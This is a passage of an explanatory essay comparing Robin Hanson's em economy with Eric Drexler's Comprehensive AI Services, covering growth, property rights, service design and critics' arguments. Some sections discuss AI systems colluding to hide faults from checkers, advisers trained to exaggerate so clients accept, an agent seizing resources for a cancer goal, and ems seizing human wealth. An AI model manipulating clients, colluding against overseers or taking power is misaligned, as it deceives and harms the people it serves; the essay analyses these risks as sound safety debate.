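It also isn't clear what $41 million would buy. A reader asked on Caplan's blog what ems would produce every month, and Hanson answered that they would mostly produce what ems need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling. A human owner would have a claim on a lot of computer hardware. She would be rich in human terms only if the em economy could also produce more houses, food and medical care, or if these stayed cheap because few people wanted them.

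### How fast would the assets grow?

Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest" claim. Hanson based it on the pattern of past growth eras and on an estimate from manufacturing. One 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in three days. If machines could make the other half as quickly, the printer could reproduce itself in a week. If those parts took ten times as long, it would need five weeks. An economy whose factories could copy both themselves and the workers who run them might then double about that fast.

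Caplan replied that zoning rules, scarce natural resources, a shortage of suitable sites, or one crucial task that ems do badly could each hold back the whole economy, even though the printer's parts would not. Hanson said that people could have made the same case against the rise of farming or industry, and that his book describes what happens once the obstacles are gone. Caplan answered that an economy doubling every month has to overcome an accelerating series of obstacles rather than a fixed list. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he said he expected only a few extra percentage points of growth a year.

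Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the debate on foom, brought up Drexler's earlier work on molecular nanotechnology. He asked what Caplan knew about the subject that Drexler didn't, since molecular-scale factories could presumably double in less than a year. The evidence favors Caplan, because a printer that can print half of itself is a long way from an economy that can double in a year. But his claim that the economy will never double in even a single year requires an obstacle that no technology can remove, and he doesn't identify one.

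The growth rate matters a great deal to a person with modest savings. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems doubled the world economy's growth rate, which would cut its doubling time from about 15 years to about seven and a half. At that pace, $10,000 becomes about $11,000 after one year, and twelve doublings take 90 years. Caplan expects humans who own ems to be "fabulously rich", but at this rate $10,000 would take about 50 years to become $1 million. If wages collapsed while output grew this slowly, most people would need financial support from others.

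### Arranging the money beforehand

Hanson's remedy is insurance that people buy while investors still consider the danger remote. He would define a measurable event, such as the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent within ten years, by some fixed date. An issuer then takes a broad fund of shares, bonds and property and splits each unit into two claims. One claim becomes the full unit if the event happens, and the other does if it doesn't. Together they always equal one unit, so the issuer takes no risk.

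Workers buy the claim that pays if mass job loss occurs. If that claim costs $5 per $100 unit, $1,000 buys a right to $20,000 of the fund. Investors who think the danger is exaggerated buy the other claim for $95 and receive $100 worth of assets if it doesn't happen. The prices would also give the public a rough estimate of the risk.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a risk of 1 per cent a year would cost about $300 a year. That premium buys a payout of around $30,000, or one year's pay. In the economy Hanson expects, which doubles every month, one year's pay invested in the fund would be plenty. If machines took most jobs but growth stayed ordinary, the worker would need perhaps twenty times as much cover, and the premium would rise to match.

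He prefers it to a promise that governments will tax the winners, because the winners may live elsewhere. Income from the first em cities might go to a few places, and a country without an em city would have little to tax. He also thinks current regulation may prevent the sale of split assets to workers.

### Why ems might respect human property

An insurance claim or a share is worth something only as long as ems honour it. Hanson's argument that they might do so relies more on law than on kindness. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer the locals. She needs them to respect her property, but they don't have to share her values. Hanson thinks they are more likely to respect it if they use the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

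Suppose a bank in an em city keeps one register of shares for both humans and retired ems. If the courts cancel the human entries, every retired em has to wonder whether its own savings are next, and every clan that has lent money for training has to worry about its loans. Lenders would then ask for higher interest. Ems could lose more from this loss of trust than they gained from the cancelled shares, even if they cared nothing for humans. Hanson accepts that working ems don't expect to become human in the way that today's workers expect to become old. But they do expect to retire, and retired ems would be vulnerable in ways similar to humans. He therefore recommends mixing human and em institutions as much as possible.

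The philosopher David Chalmers had described a different ideal, in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems those built, would always keep benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson wrote that it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep specific loyalties. Enforcement would then depend on courts that the younger generation would eventually run.

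*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* suggests that, at first glance, a creature with enough power is tempted to take a human's property when the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the human might produce with it. A human who cannot work produces almost nothing, so the cost of stealing from her provides nearly all her protection.

Ems could use taxes to take humans' wealth without breaking property law. Hanson observes that taxes can't discourage retired humans from working, which makes them unusually efficient to tax. He also thinks that giving each em one vote would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed is feasible. Under that rule, one em at the typical speed would have as many votes as a thousand humans, so a city could vote to tax away most of what its human residents owned.

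Competition between cities would undermine minimum wages, but it would also help some owners by discouraging heavy taxes on capital. Investors would move their money out of a city that imposed them. Land can't move, so a human whose wealth was a building plot in an em city would be easier to tax than one who held shares around the world.

### How long the protection would have to last

Even a reliable legal system has to last a long time by em standards. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it. At the typical em speed, two years is two thousand years of em history, and few human property rights have survived that long.

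Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human wealth, the risk would come to about 40 per cent in a single human year. His figure requires about a hundred em generations a year, which at a thousand times human speed makes each generation only ten subjective years long. With 25-year generations there would be 40 a year, and the risk would be 18 per cent in the first year and 33 per cent over two. The one-year risk is then roughly half Caplan's figure, but few people would accept it for their savings, let alone their lives.

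The calculation assumes that the odds are the same in each generation and don't depend on what happened before. Caplan thinks they would worsen as ems developed an identity of their own and saw a tiny group of humans owning most of the wealth and doing no work. The odds might also improve, if respect for old property titles became a habit and the human share shrank until it was hardly worth taking. If human assets grew half as fast as the economy, humans who began with 90 per cent of all wealth would own less than 2 per cent after a year, though they would be far richer than before.

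Hanson never claimed that people would be safe. He told Caplan that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would follow the em era. After they debated at the Soho Forum in October 2016, Caplan reported that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year. Hanson commented on Econlib that he had meant "at most" 30 per cent. Spread over 40 generations, that maximum is just under 1 per cent per generation, higher than the 0.5 per cent Caplan had assumed.

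Human owners could do little to improve these odds themselves, because the typical em would experience eleven months while a human slept for eight hours, long enough for a lawsuit to begin and end. Owners would need em lawyers and trustees to act for them, and would have the same trouble checking these agents' work that McCluskey saw for slave owners. Hanson made a similar point when a reader suggested that humans would simply control the ems, asking how much control stockholders have over public firms today.

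## 2016–2019: Drexler's economy of AI services

In Drexler's economy, AI services perform tasks for clients but don't save for retirement, own shares or vote on taxes. Drexler described how such an economy could function in documents he shared online between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, many of whom pictured advanced AI as a single powerful agent. He collected the documents in *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019.

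### Building a service and providing it

Drexler starts with a behaviour that someone wants, as software engineers often do, rather than asking how a complicated system will behave. An airport that wants its announcements in twelve languages, for example, needs translation, and its passengers don't care whether one program or twenty supply it. If a better program comes along, the airport can switch to it without changing its other systems.

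He also separates building a service from providing it. The airport's translation program doesn't need to be able to develop AI. Its developers can use far more data and computing to build it than it needs to translate any one announcement. And because a released version stays fixed, they can test the same program that will translate for passengers.

In a 2018 talk, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services serves the same purpose as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). He avoided AGI, the usual term, because people take it to mean a general agent.

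Drexler argues that armies, companies and hospitals want particular results, such as a spacecraft design or good care for a patient, which services can deliver without a general agent. He concedes that curiosity and long-standing ambition will motivate some people to build one anyway, and thinks general agents will probably arrive "unless actively prevented". He claims only that competition gives developers little reason to build them.

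### How AI research could speed itself up

Drexler argued that if advances in AI allow developers to automate any human task bit by bit, they can automate AI research too, because the parts machines don't yet do are human tasks. He pointed to work from 2017 in which programs searched for better network designs, training algorithms and training settings. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected that work to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

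Drexler describes the chain of services that build services as "loopy, not infinite". For example, researchers might use a program that designs the layouts of neural networks to produce a better network, which they build into a tool for comparing training methods. The tool could then find a better method, which they would use to train a new version of the layout program. The layout program would improve without modifying its own code, because other systems would build and test its replacement.

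If progress feeds on itself like this, a company in a hurry may want to remove the people who slow it down. Drexler thinks it could do so without giving up safety, because people can be involved in different ways. A researcher who has to approve every experiment delays the loop, but researchers can work outside it by setting its goals, judging its results, or monitoring what the new components can do and how much computing they use. The loop produces algorithms and tools, which needn't affect the outside world until someone builds an application with them. Developing applications would take longer, since people have to say what they want.

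This works only if the research systems can't affect the world directly and the monitors understand what they are watching. Drexler doesn't specify which kinds of misbehaviour the monitors should look for or how they should intervene.

### Learning from every copy

Developers can improve a service with the experience of all its copies. Drexler's example is the self-driving car. When he wrote, Tesla was building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and combining what they recorded. With N cars on the road,

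time to gather a given amount of experience = time one car would need ÷ N

training cost per car = total training cost ÷ N

Suppose, using invented figures, that safe driving requires a million hours of experience and each car drives ten hours a day. One car would need 274 years to gain that experience, while a fleet of 100,000 would need one day. If training cost $50 million, each car's share would be $500.

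Drexler applies the same division to mistakes. If developers correct each new kind of error as soon as one car makes it, any particular car has at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of making that error. Human advice also becomes practical because one owner's answer can serve the whole fleet, whereas the owner of a single robot might find it intolerable to answer a question whenever the robot met something new.

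Ems have only part of this advantage. Hanson also divides the cost of training by the number of trained copies, so with a million copies of a tax lawyer, the training cost per copy is almost nothing. But each copy learns as one person does, and a thousand copies can't merge a day's learning into one lawyer with a thousand days of experience. An em can save calendar time by running fast. At a thousand times human speed, three years of law school take about a day. Running fast doesn't help an em learn to drive on real roads, because the other cars don't speed up. Without a very good simulator, an em would need the full 274 years, which is longer than the useful career of about a century that Hanson gives ems.

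If an employer started each day's spurs from the same saved copy, the spurs would be as predictable as a released program. But unlike the program's developers, the employer would have no lessons to use in improving the next version.

Dividing by N overstates the gain if the copies all see the same things. A hundred thousand cars on one motorway learn little more than a few hundred would. Monitoring more bridges for a year also can't show how a new coating will look after twenty. Pooling is less useful for local knowledge, too. An em accountant who has spent years at one firm knows its suppliers and its bad habits, which can't be learned from other firms' data.

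Some AI researchers think general intelligence may require human-like learning, in which a curious learner explores an open-ended world. Drexler finds this plausible, but he denies that the resulting products must keep learning this way, or that a system that acquires human skills will also acquire human life goals. Developers could train a curious system in a laboratory, extract its skill at handling objects, and put that skill into a warehouse robot that does nothing else. He adds that human-like skills bring special risks, because systems with them can act directly on people and the physical world.

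### Why many narrow services could do everything

Drexler observes that superhuman abilities already exist in organisations, where specialists learn different subjects in depth and others coordinate them. A company can design an airliner, for example, which no single person can do. He expects AI to follow the same pattern for the same reasons. Design methods for computer chips differ from those for aircraft structures or chemical synthesis, so a broad design service would call on narrower ones.

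Division of labour can even appear when nobody plans it. Google had built translation systems that contained many small "expert" networks. During training, different experts specialised in different kinds of grammar and meaning, although translating a sentence looks like a single job.

Another line of research, on end-to-end training, suggested that developers might not need separate services. In end-to-end training, a network learns a whole task from examples or rewards, without parts that correspond to recognisable subtasks. A single network trained this way might learn every task. Drexler doubted that anyone could find data and rewards that would teach one undifferentiated system to drive, hold a witty conversation and do AI research. At the time, researchers had trouble getting networks to transfer skills even between similar video games.

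Drexler gave the example of a child who runs after a ball. Children do this rarely on roads but often on playgrounds, so a car that learns only from driving may be unprepared for it. A separate service that had learned about people in many settings could warn the car. Driving does benefit from knowledge gained elsewhere, but one large network trained on both roads and playgrounds might have that knowledge too. General-purpose language models have since weakened his point about transfer, because a single network can now translate, converse and write code. Some critics also expected separate services to merge because a single system would coordinate the work better.

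### Finding the right service

With millions of services on offer, a client needs a way to find the right one. Drexler proposes matching by similarity. Machine-learning systems often represent a word or picture as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The numbers act as coordinates, and the systems learn to place similar things close together. If tasks and services are placed in the same space, a request can go to the services nearest to it.

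Suppose a water company wants to detect leaks by attaching microphones to its pipes. A conversational service asks how small a leak matters and how many false alarms the company can tolerate. A model of human disapproval predicts that people will object to the microphones recording their conversations in the street, so the service raises the problem, and the company's manager asks for a system that discards speech.

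A simplified embedding might describe each task with two numbers, one for how much it involves sound and one for how much it involves pipes. Real embeddings use hundreds of numbers, which usually have no such simple meaning.

| Task or service | Sound | Pipes | Distance from the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water company's request | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Detecting worn engine bearings by ear | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
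| Scheduling pump repairs | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.71 |

If a match must be within 0.3, no existing service is close enough, so the request goes to services that develop new ones. They take the sound analysis from the bearing detector and the model of water pressure from the repair scheduler, and look for a network design that combines them. Other services try to make the result fail. The company then tests it on pipes with known leaks, and the manager decides whether to install it.

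Once thousands of copies of the service are listening to pipes, the developers can pool their recordings. The next water company with the same problem finds a service that exactly matches its task, at a distance of zero. The collection of services becomes more general by filling gaps like this one, a process Drexler calls tiling task-space. The search needn't be slow, since by 2017 researchers could find near neighbours among a billion items in milliseconds.

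He also suggests that matching could help with supervision. An inspector might not understand how a food-production system represents its plans, but could see which services it calls on. Requests about recipes and delivery would be normal, but requests about making nerve poisons and putting them in food should raise an alarm. This would catch only a system that needed another service to supply the dangerous skill.

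A nearby service may still do the job badly, so matching can only produce candidates for testing. Matching also doesn't determine which of several good candidates gets the job, or who gets computing time when there isn't enough. Drexler had worked on that problem in 1988, when he and the computer scientist Mark Miller proposed markets inside computing systems, in which programs would charge one another for services and bid for processor time and storage. They called these agoric systems, after the Greek word for a marketplace. A program could hire a specialist without knowing how it worked, much as a client does in the services model. But the 1988 proposal relied on prices to allocate work, whereas *Reframing Superintelligence* devotes far more attention to how services are built, matched and checked.

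### Which decisions people keep

Drexler expects people to hand over what he calls tactical decisions to computers. A computer can guide a defensive missile or trade shares faster than any person, so an army or bank that did this by hand could lose to one that didn't. He thinks people will keep strategic decisions, which are less urgent and have higher stakes, and where people may disagree about what would count as success.

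Competition might also push governments to let machines choose their strategies. If machines plan better than people, a government that debates its plans could lose to one that lets a machine choose. Drexler replies that a machine able to choose an excellent strategy can also suggest several, and that a leader in a hurry can pick one by instinct. A strategy can also settle fast reactions in advance. American nuclear strategy, which officials revised over decades, provides for a swift counterstrike. Leaders would gain little by giving up the final choice, and they would risk a decision they didn't want.

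The reply is persuasive only if people have enough time to think about strategic choices. They would not have that time in Hanson's economy, where ems could live through eleven months of politics in one night. Drexler's economy might have a similar problem if AI research accelerated as much as he thinks possible.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to goals that sound too broad for a machine. The AI researcher Nate Soares had imagined that a superintelligent system ordered to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that nobody needs to assign cancer research as a single task. Different services could model cells, run experiments and compare proposals, while funders, physicians, patients and regulators kept their present roles. The law already requires human oversight of much of this work, and he expects AI to help by explaining how a research plan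 would affect people.

People who choose from a list still depend on whoever draws it up. An adviser can get results by giving better advice or by making the advice harder to refuse:

expected result = chance that the client accepts × value of the result if she does

Suppose an official must choose between two flood defences. The better one is worth $10 million, and an honest description of it has a 50 per cent chance of persuading her, so the expected result is $5 million. The worse one is worth $8 million, but an exaggerated description of it has a 90 per cent chance, so the expected result is $7.2 million. If developers trained an AI system to maximise the expected result, it would exaggerate. Drexler would have them train it only on how much each defence is worth if she accepts it. The system would then compare $10 million with $8 million and gain nothing by manipulating her.

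Drexler admits that the market may reward AI advisers that flatter and mislead. If developers earn more when clients like the advice, they have a reason to build such systems, just as publishers profit from false stories that attract attention. He thinks the remedy will probably require AI that can reach large audiences too, but he doesn't explain who would pay for it.

### Could the services conspire?

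Clients who can't judge a bridge design themselves can ask other services to look for faults in it. Suppose each of five services has a 10 per cent chance of failing to report a hidden weakness. If they fail independently, all five will fail to report it once in 100,000 cases, but if they are identical copies that examine the same evidence, this may happen once in ten.

Many AI safety researchers feared a worse case, in which very capable systems deliberately cover for one another. Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile, especially among many different systems that have opposed aims and cannot see most of one another's actions, where a single defector can expose the rest. It is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. He thinks developers can make collusion difficult with little effort by using several designers and several critics,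 giving each only the information its task requires, and running fixed copies that remember nothing from one problem to the next.

A sceptic could reply that a superintelligent system doesn't need to communicate with others to collude. It might infer from very little evidence that others like it exist, reason that they will all reach the same conclusion, and join in a deception. Drexler answers that such a system would also infer that it faces unfamiliar systems whose job is to catch it, and that deception is too risky. He agrees with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the case for robust collusion depends on unstated assumptions.

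It is fair to ask for those assumptions, but the lack of a good argument for collusion doesn't show that it won't happen. Drexler's safeguards also conflict with the economics of pooled learning. Sharing costs and data favours one service with many copies, while reliable checking requires services built differently. He expects clients to pay for variety because competing proposals lead to better answers, but they may pay for less of it than safety requires.

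Hanson's clans would be much more prone to collusion. Their members share a history and many values, deal with one another constantly, and have good reasons to trust each other. A client who asked one John to check another John's work would get very little protection from Drexler's methods.

### Ems as neighbours

*Reframing Superintelligence* mentions ems only once, briefly, in a passage about the moral treatment of AI. Drexler writes that some future computer systems should count as persons, and that these might include emulations of particular people or of generic humans. A footnote gives Hanson's ems as the example. He warns that failing to treat such systems as persons would risk accidentally doing them grave harm.

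Drexler hopes that AI services can keep people safe from superintelligent AI persons without anyone having to prevent those persons from existing, limit their abilities or enslave them. Others had suggested that these were the only options. If the services were strong enough to stop anyone, human or artificial, from attacking the rest, everyone could live under "effective yet minimally-restrictive law". Hanson also relies on law, but he expects ems to run the courts and uphold human property for their own reasons. In Drexler's version, services enforce the peace, so ems don't need any particular motive for respecting it.

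The passage describes no work for ems. Drexler thinks services can solve hard problems without being minds, so a client who needs a thousand bridge designs doesn't have to create a thousand persons. He considers this fortunate because it limits what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime, the mistreatment of conscious beings inside a computer. Hanson's economy creates enormous numbers of such beings, most of them spurs that may exist for only a few hours.

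### What happens to jobs

*Reframing Superintelligence* says very little about jobs, and none of its forty numbered sections is about wages or employment. Drexler remarks that a service to one person may threaten another, and he lists employment, business models, privacy and military security among the things at risk. He warns that economic disruption may arrive sooner than people expect, and perhaps more acutely. He leaves the response to politics and law, since both those who gain and those who lose may have legitimate interests.

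Drexler's most specific remark is about AI developers. He expects their work to shift from writing systems to describing tasks and judging results. He doesn't say how many would still have jobs or what those jobs would pay. Hanson's 2001 model could in principle provide an answer, because it covers machines that take over work one job at a time. But it requires assumptions about how quickly machines improve and which jobs people do best, and Drexler doesn't provide them.

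## 2014–2019: Whole minds or separate tasks as the unit of work

Hanson gives AI services only a small role and Drexler gives ems no work, so neither had to ask what would happen if whole minds competed with single-task services for the same work. Other writers took up that question between 2014 and 2019. Some thought that firms in an em economy would break minds up into cheaper parts, in which case Hanson's economy would end up selling tasks. Others thought that developers in a services economy would merge the services into one general agent, which would turn Drexler's economy into one that runs minds.

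### Selling a mind in parts

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how minds might be split into separate modules. He imagines that people upload and copy their minds, while researchers gradually learn to isolate single faculties and connect them to faculties from other minds. An upload asks why she should know arithmetic when she can buy time on an arithmetic module whenever she does her accounts. She then asks the same about language, and finally about her personal life, which a certified "executive module" could run for her. Bostrom calls such people the Mindless Outsourcers. He returned to the idea in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he imagined an economy with highly advanced technology and nobody left to benefit from it.

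Low wages would make outsourcing hard to refuse. Suppose the em who costs $30,000 a year to run, and earns about that much, can buy a language module to do her drafting. She could then switch off part of her emulated brain and save $3,000 a year after paying for the module. The first ems to buy it would keep the savings. They would then make more copies of themselves until the wage fell to $27,000, and an em who still used her own brain for language could no longer pay for her hardware. The next module would start the process again from the lower wage, even if nobody wanted the final result.

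By the end of Bostrom's scenario, clients pay to use a mental faculty for the length of a task, and that faculty no longer belongs to any worker. This is a services economy, but its services come from parts of brains instead of training data. Bostrom regards it as a disaster because no people are left. Drexler's services aren't persons either, but his economy still has human clients who receive the results.

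Bostrom's scenario requires brains that can be divided into useful parts. Hanson's em makers copy a brain without understanding it, so they wouldn't know where language ends and memory begins. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's chapter, lists as an open question whether the builders of the first emulations will reproduce low-level functions with little understanding of thought or rely heavily on advanced neuroscience. If they have that neuroscience, firms could begin separating faculties soon after the first ems, but otherwise they would have to learn how brains work by studying ems.

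### Cutting a mind down to its job

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought researchers would quickly learn how brains work once they had ems to study. In *Book Review* (2016), his review of *The Age of Em*, he points out that researchers today can hardly open a living brain and alter it without killing the patient. With ems, they could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of one person and reload any copy that died. Peter McCluskey, in his own review of the book, also questioned Hanson's assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand, listing it among those he found most uncertain.

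Alexander expects firms to keep minds whole but narrow them. An employer could apply the effect of a stimulant only to the brain regions where it helps, and the em would have no body to suffer side effects. The employer could also control the em's reward centre so that the em wanted to think only about its current task. Such a worker would still be a copy of a person, but its employer would get something very like a service. Alexander predicts that ems would become "cogs" that could not fall in love.

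He places these ems partway towards what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea loosely inspired by the writer Nick Land. In his example, a company that makes car batteries replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program. Algorithms then replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that supply other automated companies. Each change is profitable, but eventually the economy serves nobody.

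In a follow-up, *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander conceded that the first companies have to sell to people, so even a long chain of suppliers should lead back to a human customer or investor. But a closed loop could form by accident, for example if one firm turned steel into mining robots and another used the robots to mine steel. He doesn't expect this future, because he thinks a superintelligent AI would come first. But he thinks something like it would follow from Hanson's other assumptions if human-like ems were not an important part of the workforce.

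Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human habits that look wasteful are often useful at work. Breaks raise productivity even when workers are well motivated. A wandering mind can notice problems and opportunities outside the immediate task, and workers who build relationships often do better than those who only complete tasks. Because these habits helped people's ancestors compete, Hanson expects firms to repair and adapt them instead of starting over. He gave Alexander as an example of someone an em economy would copy with few changes, since Alexander held a demanding job as a psychiatrist and still wrote long essays.

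This answer works well for jobs like Alexander's but is less convincing for the spurs that do most em work, since a spur that checks load calculations for eight hours has no career to plan and hardly any colleagues to get to know.

Copying also makes it more profitable to simplify a mind. A reader commenting under Hanson's reply pointed out that a company could take over an industry by improving one em and copying it. If an altered lawyer does the same work with 10 per cent less computing, each copy saves up to $3,000 a year, and a million copies save up to $3 billion, which would pay for a lot of brain research. As with training, the total saving depends on the number of copies, so the pressure to simplify minds would be strongest in large, uniform trades. A trade that needs only ten workers would save at most $30,000 a year, and its ems would probably stay more human.

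### Why Hanson expects minds to stay whole

In *A Tangled Task Future*, Hanson explains what he thinks a whole mind is good for. He calls tasks tangled when so many of them depend on each other that people have to coordinate them closely. Coordination is easier inside one person's head than between people, and easier inside one division of a company than between divisions, so people group tangled tasks into a single job where they can, and otherwise into a team or a firm.

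Hanson compares automation to untangling a pile of cables. People start with the loosest cable, and similarly the tasks least tangled with others tend to be automated first. He considers monitoring, estimating, operating machines and drafting designs less tangled, on average, than judging quality, making decisions, resolving conflicts and planning strategy. If a city were building a bridge, software might draft the deck's design fairly early, while a person or an em would go on settling disputes between residents, contractors and the council for much longer.

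Hanson thinks brains are good at tangled work because of how they evolved. A brain had room for only a limited number of mental tools, but natural selection had a very long time to find better ways of connecting them. Programmers have much less time, so they divide a large system into modules with few connections between them, which they can build and change separately. As they adapt the system to new circumstances, they add connections that the original design didn't allow for. Eventually the system becomes so fragile that it is cheaper to start again. Hanson calls this rot, and in the podcast episode *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025) he still argued that large codebases can't avoid it.

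Hanson doesn't expect automated programming to solve the problem. Organisations already write less integrated software than a single programmer does, and the structure of their programs tends to follow their lines of communication. He thinks programs written by other programs will probably be even less integrated. If he is right, Drexler's development services would have trouble combining old services into new ones.

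Human minds also have an advantage because they came first. Language, contracts and tools have developed around them, so replacing a mind with something very different would mean changing many of these too. Hanson compares brains to old software that companies keep because too much else depends on it.

### How ems could win back jobs from software

In another post, Hanson used these ideas to argue that ems would keep many jobs and take some back from computers. A new technology displaces an old one almost completely only if its advantage is large compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. Asphalt carries most road traffic because it beats gravel on nearly every busy road. People who have cars still walk, because a car's advantage depends on the journey. Software's quality relative to a human mind also varies widely between tasks, but better hardware helps computers on all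 of them.

In an invented example, each task's score is how much better a computer does it than a human brain for the same money. Faster, cheaper hardware adds 50 points to every score. The program adds or subtracts up to 40 points, with its contributions spread evenly across tasks and lowest on the most tangled ones. The computer therefore beats humans on every task by at least 10 points. But an em runs on the same hardware as the program, so the 50 points no longer apply and ems do better on half of the tasks.

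This assumes that an em needs no more hardware than the program, but an em has to run a whole brain, even for a job that uses only a small part of it. If we subtract 20 points from ems on every task for the extra hardware, they win a quarter of the tasks, and at 40 points they win none. Hanson observes that computers first took over simple tasks that used only a tiny fraction of human ability. Alexander's narrowed minds and Bostrom's modules will therefore be cheaper than ems unless a task uses much of the brain.

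### From 5 per cent to 80 per cent

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and 5 per cent or more without those assumptions. (Alexander's review quotes 10 per cent, perhaps from a different edition, since Hanson published a revised paperback in 2018.) After working out his argument about integrated minds, he estimated an unconditional 80 per cent chance that the book would be a useful guide, and offered to bet on it at even odds.

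These percentages measure slightly different things. The earlier figure was the minimum share of future situations that Hanson expected the book to inform. The later one is the probability that ems will, within D economic doublings of becoming as cheap as the median human worker, earn more than X per cent of world income for a time, and that the book will be a useful guide to that period. He did not give values for D or X, though he wrote that the scenario would still be "pretty relevant" if ems earned only 10 per cent.

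Hanson's claim covers only the period after ems become cheap, so it is little help in judging whether anyone will build them. He calls the 80 per cent unconditional, but his new argument contains no evidence about brain scanning or models of brain cells. It supports the narrower conclusion that ems could still find plenty of work if they arrived late. In the book, other AI had to be less than halfway to human ability when ems appeared. In the later version, software could already do most mental work, and ems would take some of it back. Hanson makes an exception for a sudden leap like foom, which he considers very unlikely.

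### Would separate services merge?

If integration makes brains so useful, AI developers have reason to want it too. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose comments Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, thought recent experience favoured integration. He wrote that systems trained end to end had beaten structured designs in computer vision and language, and that robotics seemed to be going the same way. He agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured designs tend to be ready sooner and need less computing. But he expected a single general agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one.

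Speech translation shows why merging services can help. One service could transcribe speech and pass the text to a second service that translates it. If the transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, the second service may translate a joke as a threat. A single network trained on the whole task can learn to use the tone, as well as features of the voice that nobody thought to include in a transcript. But an inspector then has no transcript to read when something goes wrong.

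In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that many tasks don't divide cleanly. His example was the essay he was writing about Drexler. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from reading and conversation, and it kept changing as he wrote, so he couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the sentences.

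Ngo accepts that a general AI may contain modules. He objects to requiring people to specify each module's role, or even to understand it, because he thinks training can find better arrangements than people can. He notes that without that requirement, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service. The services model would then no longer exclude the kind of mind Drexler wants to avoid.

Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. A contract service, a teaching service and a sales service would all need to understand people, and developing that ability three times would be wasteful. If developers built it once and the resulting system could quickly learn new tasks, they might not need separate services at all. Part of this fits Drexler's model, in which larger services already draw on common ones and broad knowledge doesn't require broad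 goals. One trained network could work on a contract and a lesson in separate sessions, with a limited task in each, so it could be general without being an agent.

How to limit the service that manages the others is less clear. A large project might need hundreds of services over several years, and the manager would have to understand the project, assign the work and adjust a long plan. Ngo expected Drexler to divide this manager into smaller services as well, and expected that the two of them would then disagree about how much this would reduce performance. Ngo thought that a powerful service would itself be hard to make safe, and that weak services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

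McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI Risk*, was more sympathetic to Drexler but worried about delay. If people divide cancer research into narrower goals and check each one, the cure might come hours or months later than from an agent working alone. McCluskey expected most people to accept the delay for safety. He couldn't think of a realistic case where delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, though he found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling". The incentive would presumably be stronger where the first to finish takes most of the reward, as when two drug companies race for a patent.

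McCluskey suggested self-driving cars as a test. He expected a car's driving software to combine more than ten independently trained modules if Drexler was right about modularity, and fewer than ten if Drexler was wrong. He made a quick search and found no clear answer. Ten is an arbitrary threshold, but an engineer could at least check the count. He also noted that learned components make up only a small part of most real machine-learning products. The rest is ordinary software, where modularity still helps. So a company could replace five learned modules with one network and still have a product made of many parts.

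### Make or buy

Hanson answered these critics in *How Lumpy AI Services?* by comparing them with Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to produce a few enormous firms. Economists study what limits a firm's size partly by looking at its choice to "make or buy", which means doing a task itself or paying another firm to do it. Making is usually better when the firm has to coordinate the task closely with its main decisions, or when a useful contract would be hard to write. Otherwise buying tends to be more efficient, and the firm stays smaller. Hanson says most scholars therefore don't expect unregulated firms to become huge.

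He thought the critics made a similar mistake about AI by assuming that past patterns in business and software hardly mattered. He accused them of a beginner's error, overestimating how easy it is to build a large system without much internal structure. Even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of structure, and he expected broader ones to need more.

The comparison depends on whether the costs that limit firms would also limit AI systems. Hanson doesn't examine these costs individually, and they differ a good deal.

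Much of the cost of running a large firm comes from the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting people who act for you to serve your interests rather than their own. A carmaker that buys its tyre supplier has to motivate and supervise people who used to depend on winning its next order. The parts of a single neural network have no wages or careers to protect, and developers can train them all towards the same result. The principal-agent problem would therefore cost much less within one AI system, unless developers rewarded its parts separately. A firm of ems would still face this cost, because ems have interests of their own.

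Managers also have limited time to read and listen, so they rely on summaries that leave things out. A computer system can move far more information, but the number of possible connections rises quickly as it grows, from 45 pairs among ten parts to 4,950 among a hundred. Developers still have to find out which connections are useful, either directly or through training, and the system needs computing power to carry the traffic. Coordinating the parts would take less effort than coordinating people, but it would still take some.

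Changing one part of an integrated system would still take a lot of work. If an airport's translation, security and scheduling share a network, a change that improves one may damage the others, so developers have to test all three again. The faster the world changes, the more often they would have to do this. A general system may also use more hardware than a simple task requires, as an em does. Engineers can reduce the waste by running only the relevant part of a network, but this brings back some of the division of labour.

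AI would also lower the cost of buying. Services could compare offers and agree on terms almost instantly, and other services could check the results. Whether integration pays depends on whether its costs fall further than the costs of buying.

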